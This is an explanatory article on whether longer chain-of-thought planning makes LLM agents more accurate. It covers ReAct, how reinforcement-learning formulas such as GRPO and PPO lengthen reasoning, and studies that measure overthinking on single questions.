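# Why Longer Chain-of-Thought Planning Does Not Reliably Make LLM Agents More Accurate

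## What chain-of-thought planning is and what is claimed against it

Chain-of-thought planning is how agents built on large language models usually decide what to do next. A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is an LLM running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search, receives the result, and chooses again until it gives an answer. Before acting, the model typically writes text to itself, called its chain of thought, and any planning happens in that text. Most developers do not build a separate planner, but train the model on whether its tasks succeed and expect planning to emerge in the chain of thought. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* that this approach makes the text much longer without reliably improving the results.

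### Chain of thought and reasoning tokens

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. To get a model to write one, the researchers put a few worked examples before the question. One test question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. On problems that take a single arithmetic step, accuracy rose very little or fell.

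A model does a round of calculation for every token, so writing more before the answer also gives it more computation. Wei and colleagues tested whether that alone explained the gain by having the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem called for, in place of the reasoning. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either. These were 2022 models imitating examples, so the result may not hold for later systems, but it separates the effect of how much a model writes before it answers from the effect of what it writes.

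Developers have since trained models to produce such text without any examples in the prompt. These are called reasoning models, and the tokens in their chains of thought are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI hides these tokens from developers who use its models but bills them as output, and says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of them. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* gives a billing example in which 312 of a response's 348 output tokens were used for reasoning, and the customer pays for all 348.

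Users can influence the amount of reasoning through an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and max. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes the setting as a signal to the model, not a strict token budget. Simon Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* gives the results of a single drawing prompt at each level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 1,906 output tokens at low effort, for 9.55 cents, and 12,638 at max, for 63.21 cents. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, used about 2,300 tokens at both low and medium. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from one drawing per setting and include the tokens for the drawing's code.

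### The agent loop

An agent reasons repeatedly, with new information coming in between, whereas a model that answers a single question reasons once. For example, an agent with a search tool might be asked whether the architect of the Sydney Opera House was still alive when UNESCO added the building to its World Heritage List.

In the first turn, the model writes that it needs the architect's name and the year of the listing, and that a page about the building probably gives both. It searches for the building, and the tool returns the name Jørn Utzon and the year 2007. In the second turn, the model works from the question, its earlier text and this result. It writes that only the date of Utzon's death is missing and searches for Utzon, and the tool returns November 2008. In the third turn, it compares the dates and ends the run with the answer "yes". The whole record of reasoning, actions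 and results is a trajectory. When Deng and colleagues report reasoning tokens per trajectory, they count everything the agent generated over all its turns and leave out only what the tools returned.

This pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". *ReAct* enlarges the agent's set of actions from A, the actions that do something in the environment, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A choice from L is called a "thought". A thought only adds text that the model can draw on later. It changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation. For question answering, the environment was Wikipedia, and the agent could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

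The additional text helped most in long tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71 percent of games and the best prompt without thoughts in 45 percent. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the rates were 40.0 and 30.1 percent. The thoughts helped less on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. ReAct got 27.4 percent right, compared with 25.7 percent for acting without thoughts and 29.4 percent for a chain of thought with no access to Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of the failures by hand and attributed 47 percent of ReAct's to faulty reasoning, including runs stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. They attributed 16 percent of the plain chain of thought's failures to faulty reasoning and 56 percent to invented facts, which accounted for none of ReAct's.

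Later writers often describe ReAct as reasoning before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), for example, call it an "always-plan" strategy in *Learning When to Plan*. That description fits the question tasks, where thoughts and actions strictly alternated. In the game and shopping tasks, however, Yao and colleagues wanted thoughts only at the most useful points. Already in 2022, they let the model decide when to think, guided only by a few human-written examples.

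Researchers also dispute why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, disrupted performance. The finding concerns models guided by examples, so it applies less to today's agents, which developers train to reason between tool calls. It is still an early reason not to assume that an agent succeeded because of the reasoning that came before.

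### What counts as planning

An agent can reason before acting without planning. In the third turn of the opera house example, the agent compares 2007 with 2008 but doesn't consider any later steps. Deng and colleagues define planning as proposing possible actions, predicting the state each would lead to, and choosing the sequence expected to make the most progress toward the goal. In their formal version, the value of a sequence is the reward along the predicted states plus an estimate of how good the last state is, with every outcome weighted by its predicted probability. Nobody can compute this value exactly for a realistic task, so planners approximate it.

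In the first turn of the example, a planning agent might weigh two searches. A page about the building should give the architect's name and the listing year, leaving one more search. UNESCO's own list should give the year but perhaps not the architect, which would leave two. The agent therefore starts with the building. This plan has a horizon of two searches and an answer, and it still holds in the second turn, so the agent doesn't need a new one. Paglieri and colleagues stress that this differs from answering a single question, because one plan can guide several actions before the agent has to replan. This raises the question of when planning is worthwhile.

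A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the state that an action will lead to. It can be the language model itself. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) describes a method called Reasoning-via-Planning, which prompts the LLM to predict the state that would follow a given step. A search algorithm can then compare several predicted paths before the agent commits to one. The ordinary agent loop has no such prompt, so the LLM predicts the next state only if it happens to do so in its chain of thought.

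### A formula for the usual agent

Deng and colleagues put the ordinary design into one line. Without their time indices, it reads:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_{z} p(a \mid s, z)\, p(z \mid s)$$

Here s is the agent's estimate of the situation, which for a text agent is based on the question, the earlier reasoning and actions, and the tool results so far. The action a is a tool call or a final answer, and z is the text the model writes before acting. The term p(z | s) is the probability that the model writes z given s, and p(a | s, z) is the probability that it then takes action a. Σ sums the products of these probabilities over every text the model could write. In an actual run, the model writes one of these texts and acts on it.

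Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model can write only two texts in the first turn of the opera house task. With probability 0.6, it writes a plan like the one above, after which it searches for the building 90 percent of the time. With probability 0.4, it writes a digression on modern architecture, after which it makes that search 50 percent of the time. The overall probability of the search is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

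A plan and a digression enter the sum in the same way, because z can be any string, even an empty one. The formula has no variable for whether to plan or how many steps ahead to look, and no separate term for predicted states. In this sense, the reasoning is undifferentiated. The equation follows from the rules of probability and holds for any agent that writes before it acts, so it is not itself a defect, but it shows that the design leaves these choices to training. If the training signal is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result is right, training raises the probability of texts that tend to come before right results, whether or not they contain plans.

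Free-form reasoning can evidently contain a plan, or much of one, so Deng and colleagues go too far when they write that z lacks beliefs about the current state and predictions of future ones. To train one version of SR²AM, their system with an explicit planning stage, they had a language model reconstruct plans from the free-form reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has no such stage. They chose those traces because the text contained useful material for planning, though the annotating model also saw the later actions and may have supplied part of the plans itself. The more defensible complaint is that free-form reasoning is not guaranteed to contain a plan and gives developers no separate part to inspect or adjust.

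### Three claims in one charge

The objection that Deng and colleagues raise bundles together three claims, which call for different evidence:

1. Length: training an agent end to end, with the whole model adjusted toward task success, makes its reasoning longer.
2. Accuracy: the extra length does not reliably produce more right answers.
3. Control: the trouble comes from the lack of any mechanism that governs whether, how far and in what form the agent plans.

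The length claim is about what happens during training and is not in itself a criticism. If accuracy rose in step with the token count, longer reasoning would be what better answers required. The claim also does not imply that each new model reasons at greater length than the last. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of its newest models, reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A comparison of finished products cannot show how outcome rewards affect length when nothing limits it, but it does show that developers can get more accuracy without more text.

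The claim about accuracy is only that longer planning does not reliably improve it, which is much weaker than claiming that it never does. A dozen benchmarks on which longer reasoning helps would therefore not refute it. Refuting it would require showing that the gain is dependable enough for users to raise the effort setting without first testing whether that helps on their task. OpenAI and Anthropic both currently recommend such testing for their higher settings.

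Extra reasoning can fail by wasting tokens or by making a correct answer wrong. Suppose the agent has both dates after 300 reasoning tokens and then writes 3,000 more. If the answer is still "yes", the extra text has added some delay and wasted about 15 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. If the model instead reasons that it may have found the wrong Utzon and answers "no", the extra text has made a correct answer wrong. Both are overthinking, but only the second lowers accuracy, so evidence of wasted tokens is not evidence of lower accuracy. In a long run, though, wasted tokens can also lead to a lost answer, because reasoning takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can handle at once. OpenAI warns that a response can hit the limit before any visible answer appears.

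The control claim is the hardest to establish because it is causal. Longer reasoning could instead fail because the model lacks a fact that reasoning can't supply, because the search tool returns poor pages, or because the model is bad at predicting what its actions lead to and would plan badly however its planning was regulated. A fair test would compare agents with the same underlying model, tools and training effort that differ only in whether something regulates their planning. Deng and colleagues are also cautious, writing that the need for ever-longer reasoning "may be a consequence" of the undifferentiated design.

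The premise that nothing regulates the reasoning is also partly out of date. Anthropic says its current models determine on each request whether to reason and how much, and can skip reasoning after a tool result even at the highest effort setting. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Both mechanisms control how much a model reasons, but not how many steps ahead it plans or whether the plan includes a prediction that the next tool result could prove wrong.

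## Why reinforcement learning makes reasoning longer

According to Deng and colleagues, some kinds of training make an agent's reasoning much longer. This training usually includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts at a task. Some researchers attribute this growth to a flaw in a widely used training formula, or to problems that the model keeps getting wrong. Others think the reasoning gets longer because longer reasoning works. These explanations can all be partly true. In some training runs, however, the reasoning gets shorter.

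### One training step

A training step starts with a question whose answer a program can check, such as a math problem with a numerical solution. The model writes several answers, each with its own chain of thought. The program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less probable.

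The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each. The reward covered the correctness of the result and a simple format rule, and left the content of the reasoning free. The algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. It gives answer i an advantage:

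$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

R_i is that answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards of the whole group. If 8 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.26. If all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the question gives no signal about which answers to prefer.

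GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, point out that when a chain of thought reaches the right answer and then abandons it, GRPO penalizes the steps that got there along with the rest. By the same logic, a pointless recheck in a correct response gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

### No price on tokens

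An outcome reward is the same for a correct answer of 500 tokens as for one of 30,000. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor, γ, can reduce the value of later rewards. But *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers commonly set γ to 1 when they train language models, which means later rewards are not discounted.

Consider a hypothetical model that gets half its answers right and uses 1,000 tokens for each. Rechecking an answer takes another 3,000 tokens. In every 100 answers, rechecking corrects three wrong ones and makes one right one wrong. This raises accuracy from 50 to 52 percent, so RL will tend to make rechecking more common even though it quadruples the length. If each correct answer earns one point, a penalty of 0.00001 points per token would reverse this, because the extra tokens would reduce the average reward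 by 0.03 points and the higher accuracy would add only 0.02.

The lack of a length penalty explains why little keeps answers short, but not why they get longer. If a habit corrects as many answers as it spoils, an outcome reward on average neither strengthens nor removes it. Some training setups also discourage length unintentionally. An answer that hits the token limit before reaching a result earns nothing. In PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm, developers often subtract a small penalty at every token for departing from the original model, which Guo and colleagues suggest may implicitly penalize length.

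RL can only strengthen habits that already appear in the model's answers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait", which often begins a recheck, in 18 RL runs. The runs started from base models (models that have only learned to continue text) that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 runs.

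When a model already used the word "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on its frequency depended on the training recipe. In one run with the open model OLMo-3, "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to open sentences with "Wait" and then trained it with GRPO. The word disappeared, accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent, and the average answer shrank from 2,466 to 767 tokens. A tight token limit probably caused some of the shortening, but the word also disappeared under a looser limit. Outcome rewards therefore do not preserve every such habit, although a model can recheck its work without writing "wait".

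### The length bias in GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that the GRPO formula itself adds a push toward longer answers. In the version they analyzed, training maximizes

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{S_i}{L_i}\right],\qquad S_i = \sum_{t}\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ c_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\right)$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over questions and sampled answers, G is the number of answers per question, L_i is the number of tokens in answer i, and S_i is the sum of one term per token in that answer. The ratio r is a token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The value c is the same ratio limited to a set range around 1, which removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1 in a single update. Dividing by L_i causes the bias. At the start of an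 update every ratio is 1, so each token's weight in the gradient is proportional to the advantage divided by the length of the answer.

If a model gets a question right in half of its attempts, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Training divides this by the answer's length, so each token receives −1/1,000 in a 1,000-token wrong answer and −1/10,000 in a 10,000-token one. If both answers contain a useless restart, training discourages it one-tenth as strongly per token in the longer answer.

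To correct this, Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right":

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\tilde{S}_i\right],\qquad \tilde{S}_i = \sum_{t}\min\left(r_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ c_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i\right),\qquad \tilde{A}_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

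The wrong answers in the example now have an advantage of −0.5, and every token gets that full amount:

| Wrong answer | GRPO, per token | GRPO, whole answer | Dr. GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −0.5 | −500 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.0001 | −1 | −0.5 | −5,000 |

Only comparisons within a column matter, because developers set the overall size of the updates separately.

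GRPO's division has the opposite effect on right answers, giving short ones a larger boost per token than long ones. The net effect on length therefore depends on how many answers are wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and reports that a related training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both cases, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. When Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with both formulas, it averaged 58.1 percent on four math benchmarks with Dr. GRPO and 57.0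 percent with GRPO, so the correction does not seem to reduce accuracy. But some growth remained after the correction and needs another explanation.

The bias also appears outside GRPO. The PPO formula does not divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked do.

### Unsolved problems and the sign of the reward

Fatemi and colleagues blame the problems on which the model fails. Their analysis starts from PPO, which trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the final reward while the answer is still in progress. PPO uses these predictions to give each token its own advantage. A parameter λ, often 0.95, controls how far back from the end of the answer the final reward has an influence. Fatemi and colleagues show that when λ is below 1, the average loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is approximately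 proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus a bounded error. T is the length of the answer in tokens. R is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction, and they assume that it has the same sign as the reward. They gave +1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a response with no answer in the required format. If R is −0.5 and λ is 0.95, the expression equals 10/T, or 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. A long failure thus has a lower loss than a short one. With a positive R the loss is negative, and it is lowest for short answers.

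To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward stayed at −0.5. The loss fell as the answers got longer. They also trained the model on three sets of four problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition. It initially solved these in 16 to 37.5 percent of attempts. Accuracy rose and answers became shorter on every set, under both PPO and GRPO.

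Fatemi and colleagues therefore recommend a second round of RL on problems that the model solves at least sometimes. Using only eight training problems, this second round cut the small model's average answer length across four benchmarks from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 percent. The accuracy gain came entirely from a multiple-choice science test, where accuracy rose by 12.5 points. Accuracy fell by one to three points on all three math benchmarks.

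The loss formula does not fully explain how training makes answers longer, because an update changes the probabilities of tokens in answers the model has already written and cannot reduce the loss by lengthening those answers. The argument about GRPO comes closer to an explanation. A finished answer ends with a special token that stops the text. When the answer is wrong, the update makes that token less probable at that point, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing.

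### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both groups conclude that wrong answers push the model toward longer reasoning and right answers push it toward shorter reasoning, so reasoning can get longer without getting better. But Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu and colleagues' explanation, objecting that a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. This is true of the answer as a whole, which is why both wrong answers in the table have a GRPO total of −1. However, Liu and colleagues' explanation is about the push on each token, and the objection doesn't apply to that.

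The two accounts are also closer than this dispute suggests. Leaving aside the error term, the advantages that PPO gives to the tokens of a long answer add up to about R/(1 − λ), whatever its length, T. The result of Fatemi and colleagues depends on T only because they average the loss over the tokens. Liu and colleagues found the same division in the open-source code and regard it as a mistake.

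To remedy this, Liu and colleagues change the formula, whereas Fatemi and colleagues keep it and choose which problems to train on. The second remedy depends on the algorithm, because GRPO gives every answer to a problem an advantage of zero when all of them fail. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four problems that the model could not solve, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They think this happened because the only remaining term in their loss, a penalty for departing from the original model, was smaller for short answers. Problems that the model never solves can therefore lengthen reasoning under PPO, but under GRPO the model must solve them at least occasionally.

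*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) combines the two accounts. On a hard training set the model gives more wrong answers, and because GRPO divides by length, it favors longer wrong answers until the model can solve most of the questions. This reading seems the most plausible, since changing either the formula or the problems changed answer length.

### Length and accuracy in DeepSeek-R1

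The best-known case of answers growing longer during training looks much more favorable to long reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its average answer grew steadily longer. Guo and colleagues say the model learned to use hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore and improve its solutions. After 8,200 steps they doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. If the extra tokens had been padding, raising the limit should not have helped. But this was a single run, and some of the gain may have come from answers that the old limit had cut off.

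The length bias also does not fit this case well. Liu and colleagues gave 500 math questions to DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model. Right answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while wrong answers averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, whereas the bias should mainly lengthen wrong answers. The bias may not even have been present, because the GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

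Still, training can raise length and accuracy together without one causing the other. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding length directly made a model's answers much longer but left its accuracy about the same. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers with and without signs of self-reflection, such as rechecking a step. On nearly half of the questions they examined, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. This suggests that self-reflection is not always useful, although the answers containing it did better on the other questions.

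RL can also shorten answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median answer became shorter during training for two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the same model and algorithm produced longer answers when the training data combined a visual reasoning set with a math set, and much shorter ones with the visual set alone. The paper attributes this to models drifting toward whatever length earns more reward on the training data. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO reduced answer length almost to zero.

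### Telling useful growth from artefact

If the added reasoning is useful, a model trained the same way but kept brief should be less accurate, and reasoning should lengthen mostly on questions the model still gets wrong. If the added length is an artefact of training, developers should be able to remove it without losing accuracy, and it should also appear on questions the model already answers reliably. Two studies from 2026 made these comparisons, though only on single questions and with models of at most 32 billion parameters.

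In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that answers grew longer even on questions the model had answered correctly in every attempt when RL began. Such questions have an advantage of zero in GRPO, so training on them should not make answers longer. The growth also appeared on test questions not used in training. Words such as "however" and "wait" became more common on both easy and hard questions, with the larger increase on hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model acquires these habits on hard questions, where they help, and carries them over to easy ones because the same network answers both. If so, correcting the GRPO formula would not necessarily prevent the growth on easy questions.

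In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models many times on the same data for the same number of steps. They changed only how the training treated length, using penalties of different strengths in most runs. In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then leveled off or fell. One 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7 percent on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens. When trained without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5 percent. The run without a penalty gave equal weight to every token in a group of answers, so GRPO's division by length cannot have caused its long answers. However, a 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

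Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and found that the most common one was right more often as answers grew longer, even where the average accuracy of a single answer had stopped improving or was declining. The individual answers had become more scattered around the most common one. The extra length can therefore help someone who samples many answers and takes the most common, but someone who asks only once may pay for more tokens and get a worse answer.

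## Overthinking on single questions

Training can lengthen reasoning without improving it, but how the extra length affects any particular answer is a separate question. A model's longer answers are usually less accurate than its shorter ones. This alone doesn't show overthinking, because models reason longer on hard questions and also miss them more often.

### Why pooled comparisons mislead

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, with these invented results:

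| Questions | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 10 of 10 right (100%) |
| Hard | 2 of 10 right (20%) | 27 of 90 right (30%) |
| All | 83 of 100 right (83%) | 37 of 100 right (37%) |

The long chains score ten points higher than the short ones on both easy and hard questions, but 46 points lower when the results are pooled, because most of the long chains come from hard questions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

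Published work sometimes blames overthinking for a drop in accuracy that problem difficulty could explain. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) let R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, reason for as long as it chose on competition math problems. It was right 71.9 percent of the time when it used fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7 percent of the time when it used more than 12,000. They take this as a sign that overthinking occurs naturally, but the comparison pools easy and hard problems, and they note that the long answers tended to come from the harder ones.

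Researchers can control for differences between questions by comparing reasoning lengths on the same question. They can have the model answer it many times and compare the long attempts with the short ones, force the model to reason for a set number of tokens, or cut a finished chain at successive points and check what the model would have answered at each.

### Many answers to one question

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so its chains of thought on the same question differ in length. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open models answer each question 20 times. They then scored the answer with the shortest chain, the one with the longest and one picked at random. They left out chains that ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens, so the long ones did not fail merely because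 they were cut off. These are the average accuracies on three math competitions:

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Choosing the longest chain hurts accuracy more clearly than choosing the shortest helps. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the longest chain was 5 to 13 points less accurate than a random one. The shortest was at most 4 points more accurate than a random one, and for DeepSeek-R1 it was slightly less accurate.

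Hard questions still needed more reasoning. The models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the third of questions they found hardest as on the third they found easiest. On the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, correct chains were no shorter than incorrect ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also reports that the effect of length depends on difficulty, comparing each chain's length with the average for correct answers to the same question. Length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length and fell for shorter and longer chains.

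Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but long chains may still start differently from short ones. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and also found that longer chains were less accurate within a problem. The researchers read chains of different lengths and found that the long ones typically contained an early critical mistake, such as a wrong solution path, from which the model rarely recovered. In such cases the mistake causes both the length and the wrong answer, so stopping sooner would have saved tokens without correcting the answer.

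In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to separate the effect of a chain's length from the effect of its line of reasoning. They sampled many answers per question from 25 models and paired a shorter chain with one at least 1.5 times as long that another language model judged to follow the same plan. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. Among the matched pairs, the disadvantage of long chains almost disappeared. Across 13 reasoning models from several developers, the longer chain was 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500. Models from the same family as R1-32B were 1.9 points more accurate with the longer chain.

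Wang and Reid also looked at what the additional tokens contained. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference to which chain was right. Checking a result was more common when the longer chain was right and the shorter one wrong. In a separate experiment, they gave models wordier rewrites of the same reasoning, which typically raised accuracy by one to four points. Filler of the same length did not produce this gain, similar to what Wei and colleagues found in 2022 with a row of dots.

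This is good evidence that length by itself does little harm. It is weaker evidence against harmful overthinking, because comparing only pairs that follow the same plan leaves out many chains in which the model gave up a good plan for a worse one. If long reasoning usually spoils answers this way, the matching removes the cases that would show the harm.

Hassid and colleagues came closer to an experiment on length by training models on chains of different lengths. They sampled ten chains for each of 1,000 questions, then trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest chain for each question, one on the longest and one on a random chain. The copy trained on short chains averaged 57.9 percent in the math competitions, compared with 56.0 for long chains and 56.3 for random ones. It also used about 6 percent fewer tokens than the copy trained on random chains. The gain in accuracy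 is small, and brevity may not have caused it, because the short chains probably contained more correct answers.

### Forcing a set length

Zhou and colleagues also controlled the length directly, with a method called budget forcing. If the model tries to finish before it has used its budget, the software adds the word "Wait" and the model continues. When the budget runs out, the software ends the reasoning and the model must answer. They tried every budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500, and at each step counted the answers that changed:

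$$\text{flip ratio} = \frac{\text{answers that changed from right to wrong}}{\text{answers that changed from wrong to right}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the additional tokens lost more right answers than they gained. These are the results for R1-32B on GPQA Diamond:

| Budget in tokens | Accuracy | Flip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 48.2% | 0.51 |
| 8,000 | 54.8% | 0.93 |
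| 10,000 | 55.6% | 1.18 |
| 12,000 | 54.9% | 1.67 |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 2.84 |

The evidence that accuracy rises is much stronger than the evidence that it later falls. Between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, the model's score rose by about 28 of the 198 questions. Between 10,000 and 16,000, it fell by about five. If eight answers had turned wrong and three had turned right, for instance, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five. The flip ratio makes the decline look larger because it compares the changes in each direction without showing how many there were. Few answers change late in a chain, so a ratio of 2.84 can accompany a small loss.

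The same study reports that the flip ratio on AIME passes 1 at about 7,000 tokens, but the counts behind this figure cannot be right. From 1,000 tokens onward, they include 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, which would be a net gain of 111 right answers on a set of 60 problems. The reported fall in AIME accuracy, from 55.8 percent at 12,000 tokens to 54.9 percent at 16,000, equals about half a problem.

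Budget forcing also does more than lengthen the chain, because inserting "Wait" when a model is about to answer nudges it to doubt that answer. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues compared forced chains with equally long ones that the model wrote without forcing, and accuracy fell with length in both. But the unforced chains came from different problems, so length is again confounded with difficulty.

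Their results on MATH-500, which grades its problems from level 1 to level 5, are more useful for choosing a token budget. R1-32B did best with about 1,000 tokens at level 1 and 7,500 at level 5, so a single budget for all questions would waste tokens on some and be too small for others.

### Cutting a chain at successive points

Some chains of thought reach the answer long before they end. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum in the title. The model solved the problem 13 times in a single 901-token response, and the first solution took 39 tokens. The response's outcome efficiency, the share of its tokens used by the time the right answer first appeared, was therefore 4.3 percent.

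They then divided responses to three sets of math problems into separate solutions. In more than 92 percent of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution already had it. The models also gave slightly more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones, and the later solutions often repeated an earlier approach. This was early and clear evidence of waste, but it could not show whether long reasoning makes answers less accurate, because a response that reached the right answer and then dropped it counted the same as one that kept it.

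A model can write much more reasoning than it needs and still be accurate. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge answers to MATH-500, and it labeled 89 percent of Phi-4-reasoning's answers as over-reasoned. Phi-4-reasoning was also the most accurate of the three models they tested, at 92.4 percent. Because the label is one model's rating of another's text, it is a much rougher measure than checking what the model would have answered earlier in its reasoning.

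Researchers can test how much of a chain a model needs by cutting it at some point, inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, and letting the model answer from what is left. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* with correct chains from four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500. On average, they could remove between 61 and 93 percent of the steps from the end and the model would still answer correctly. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median chain needed only its first step.

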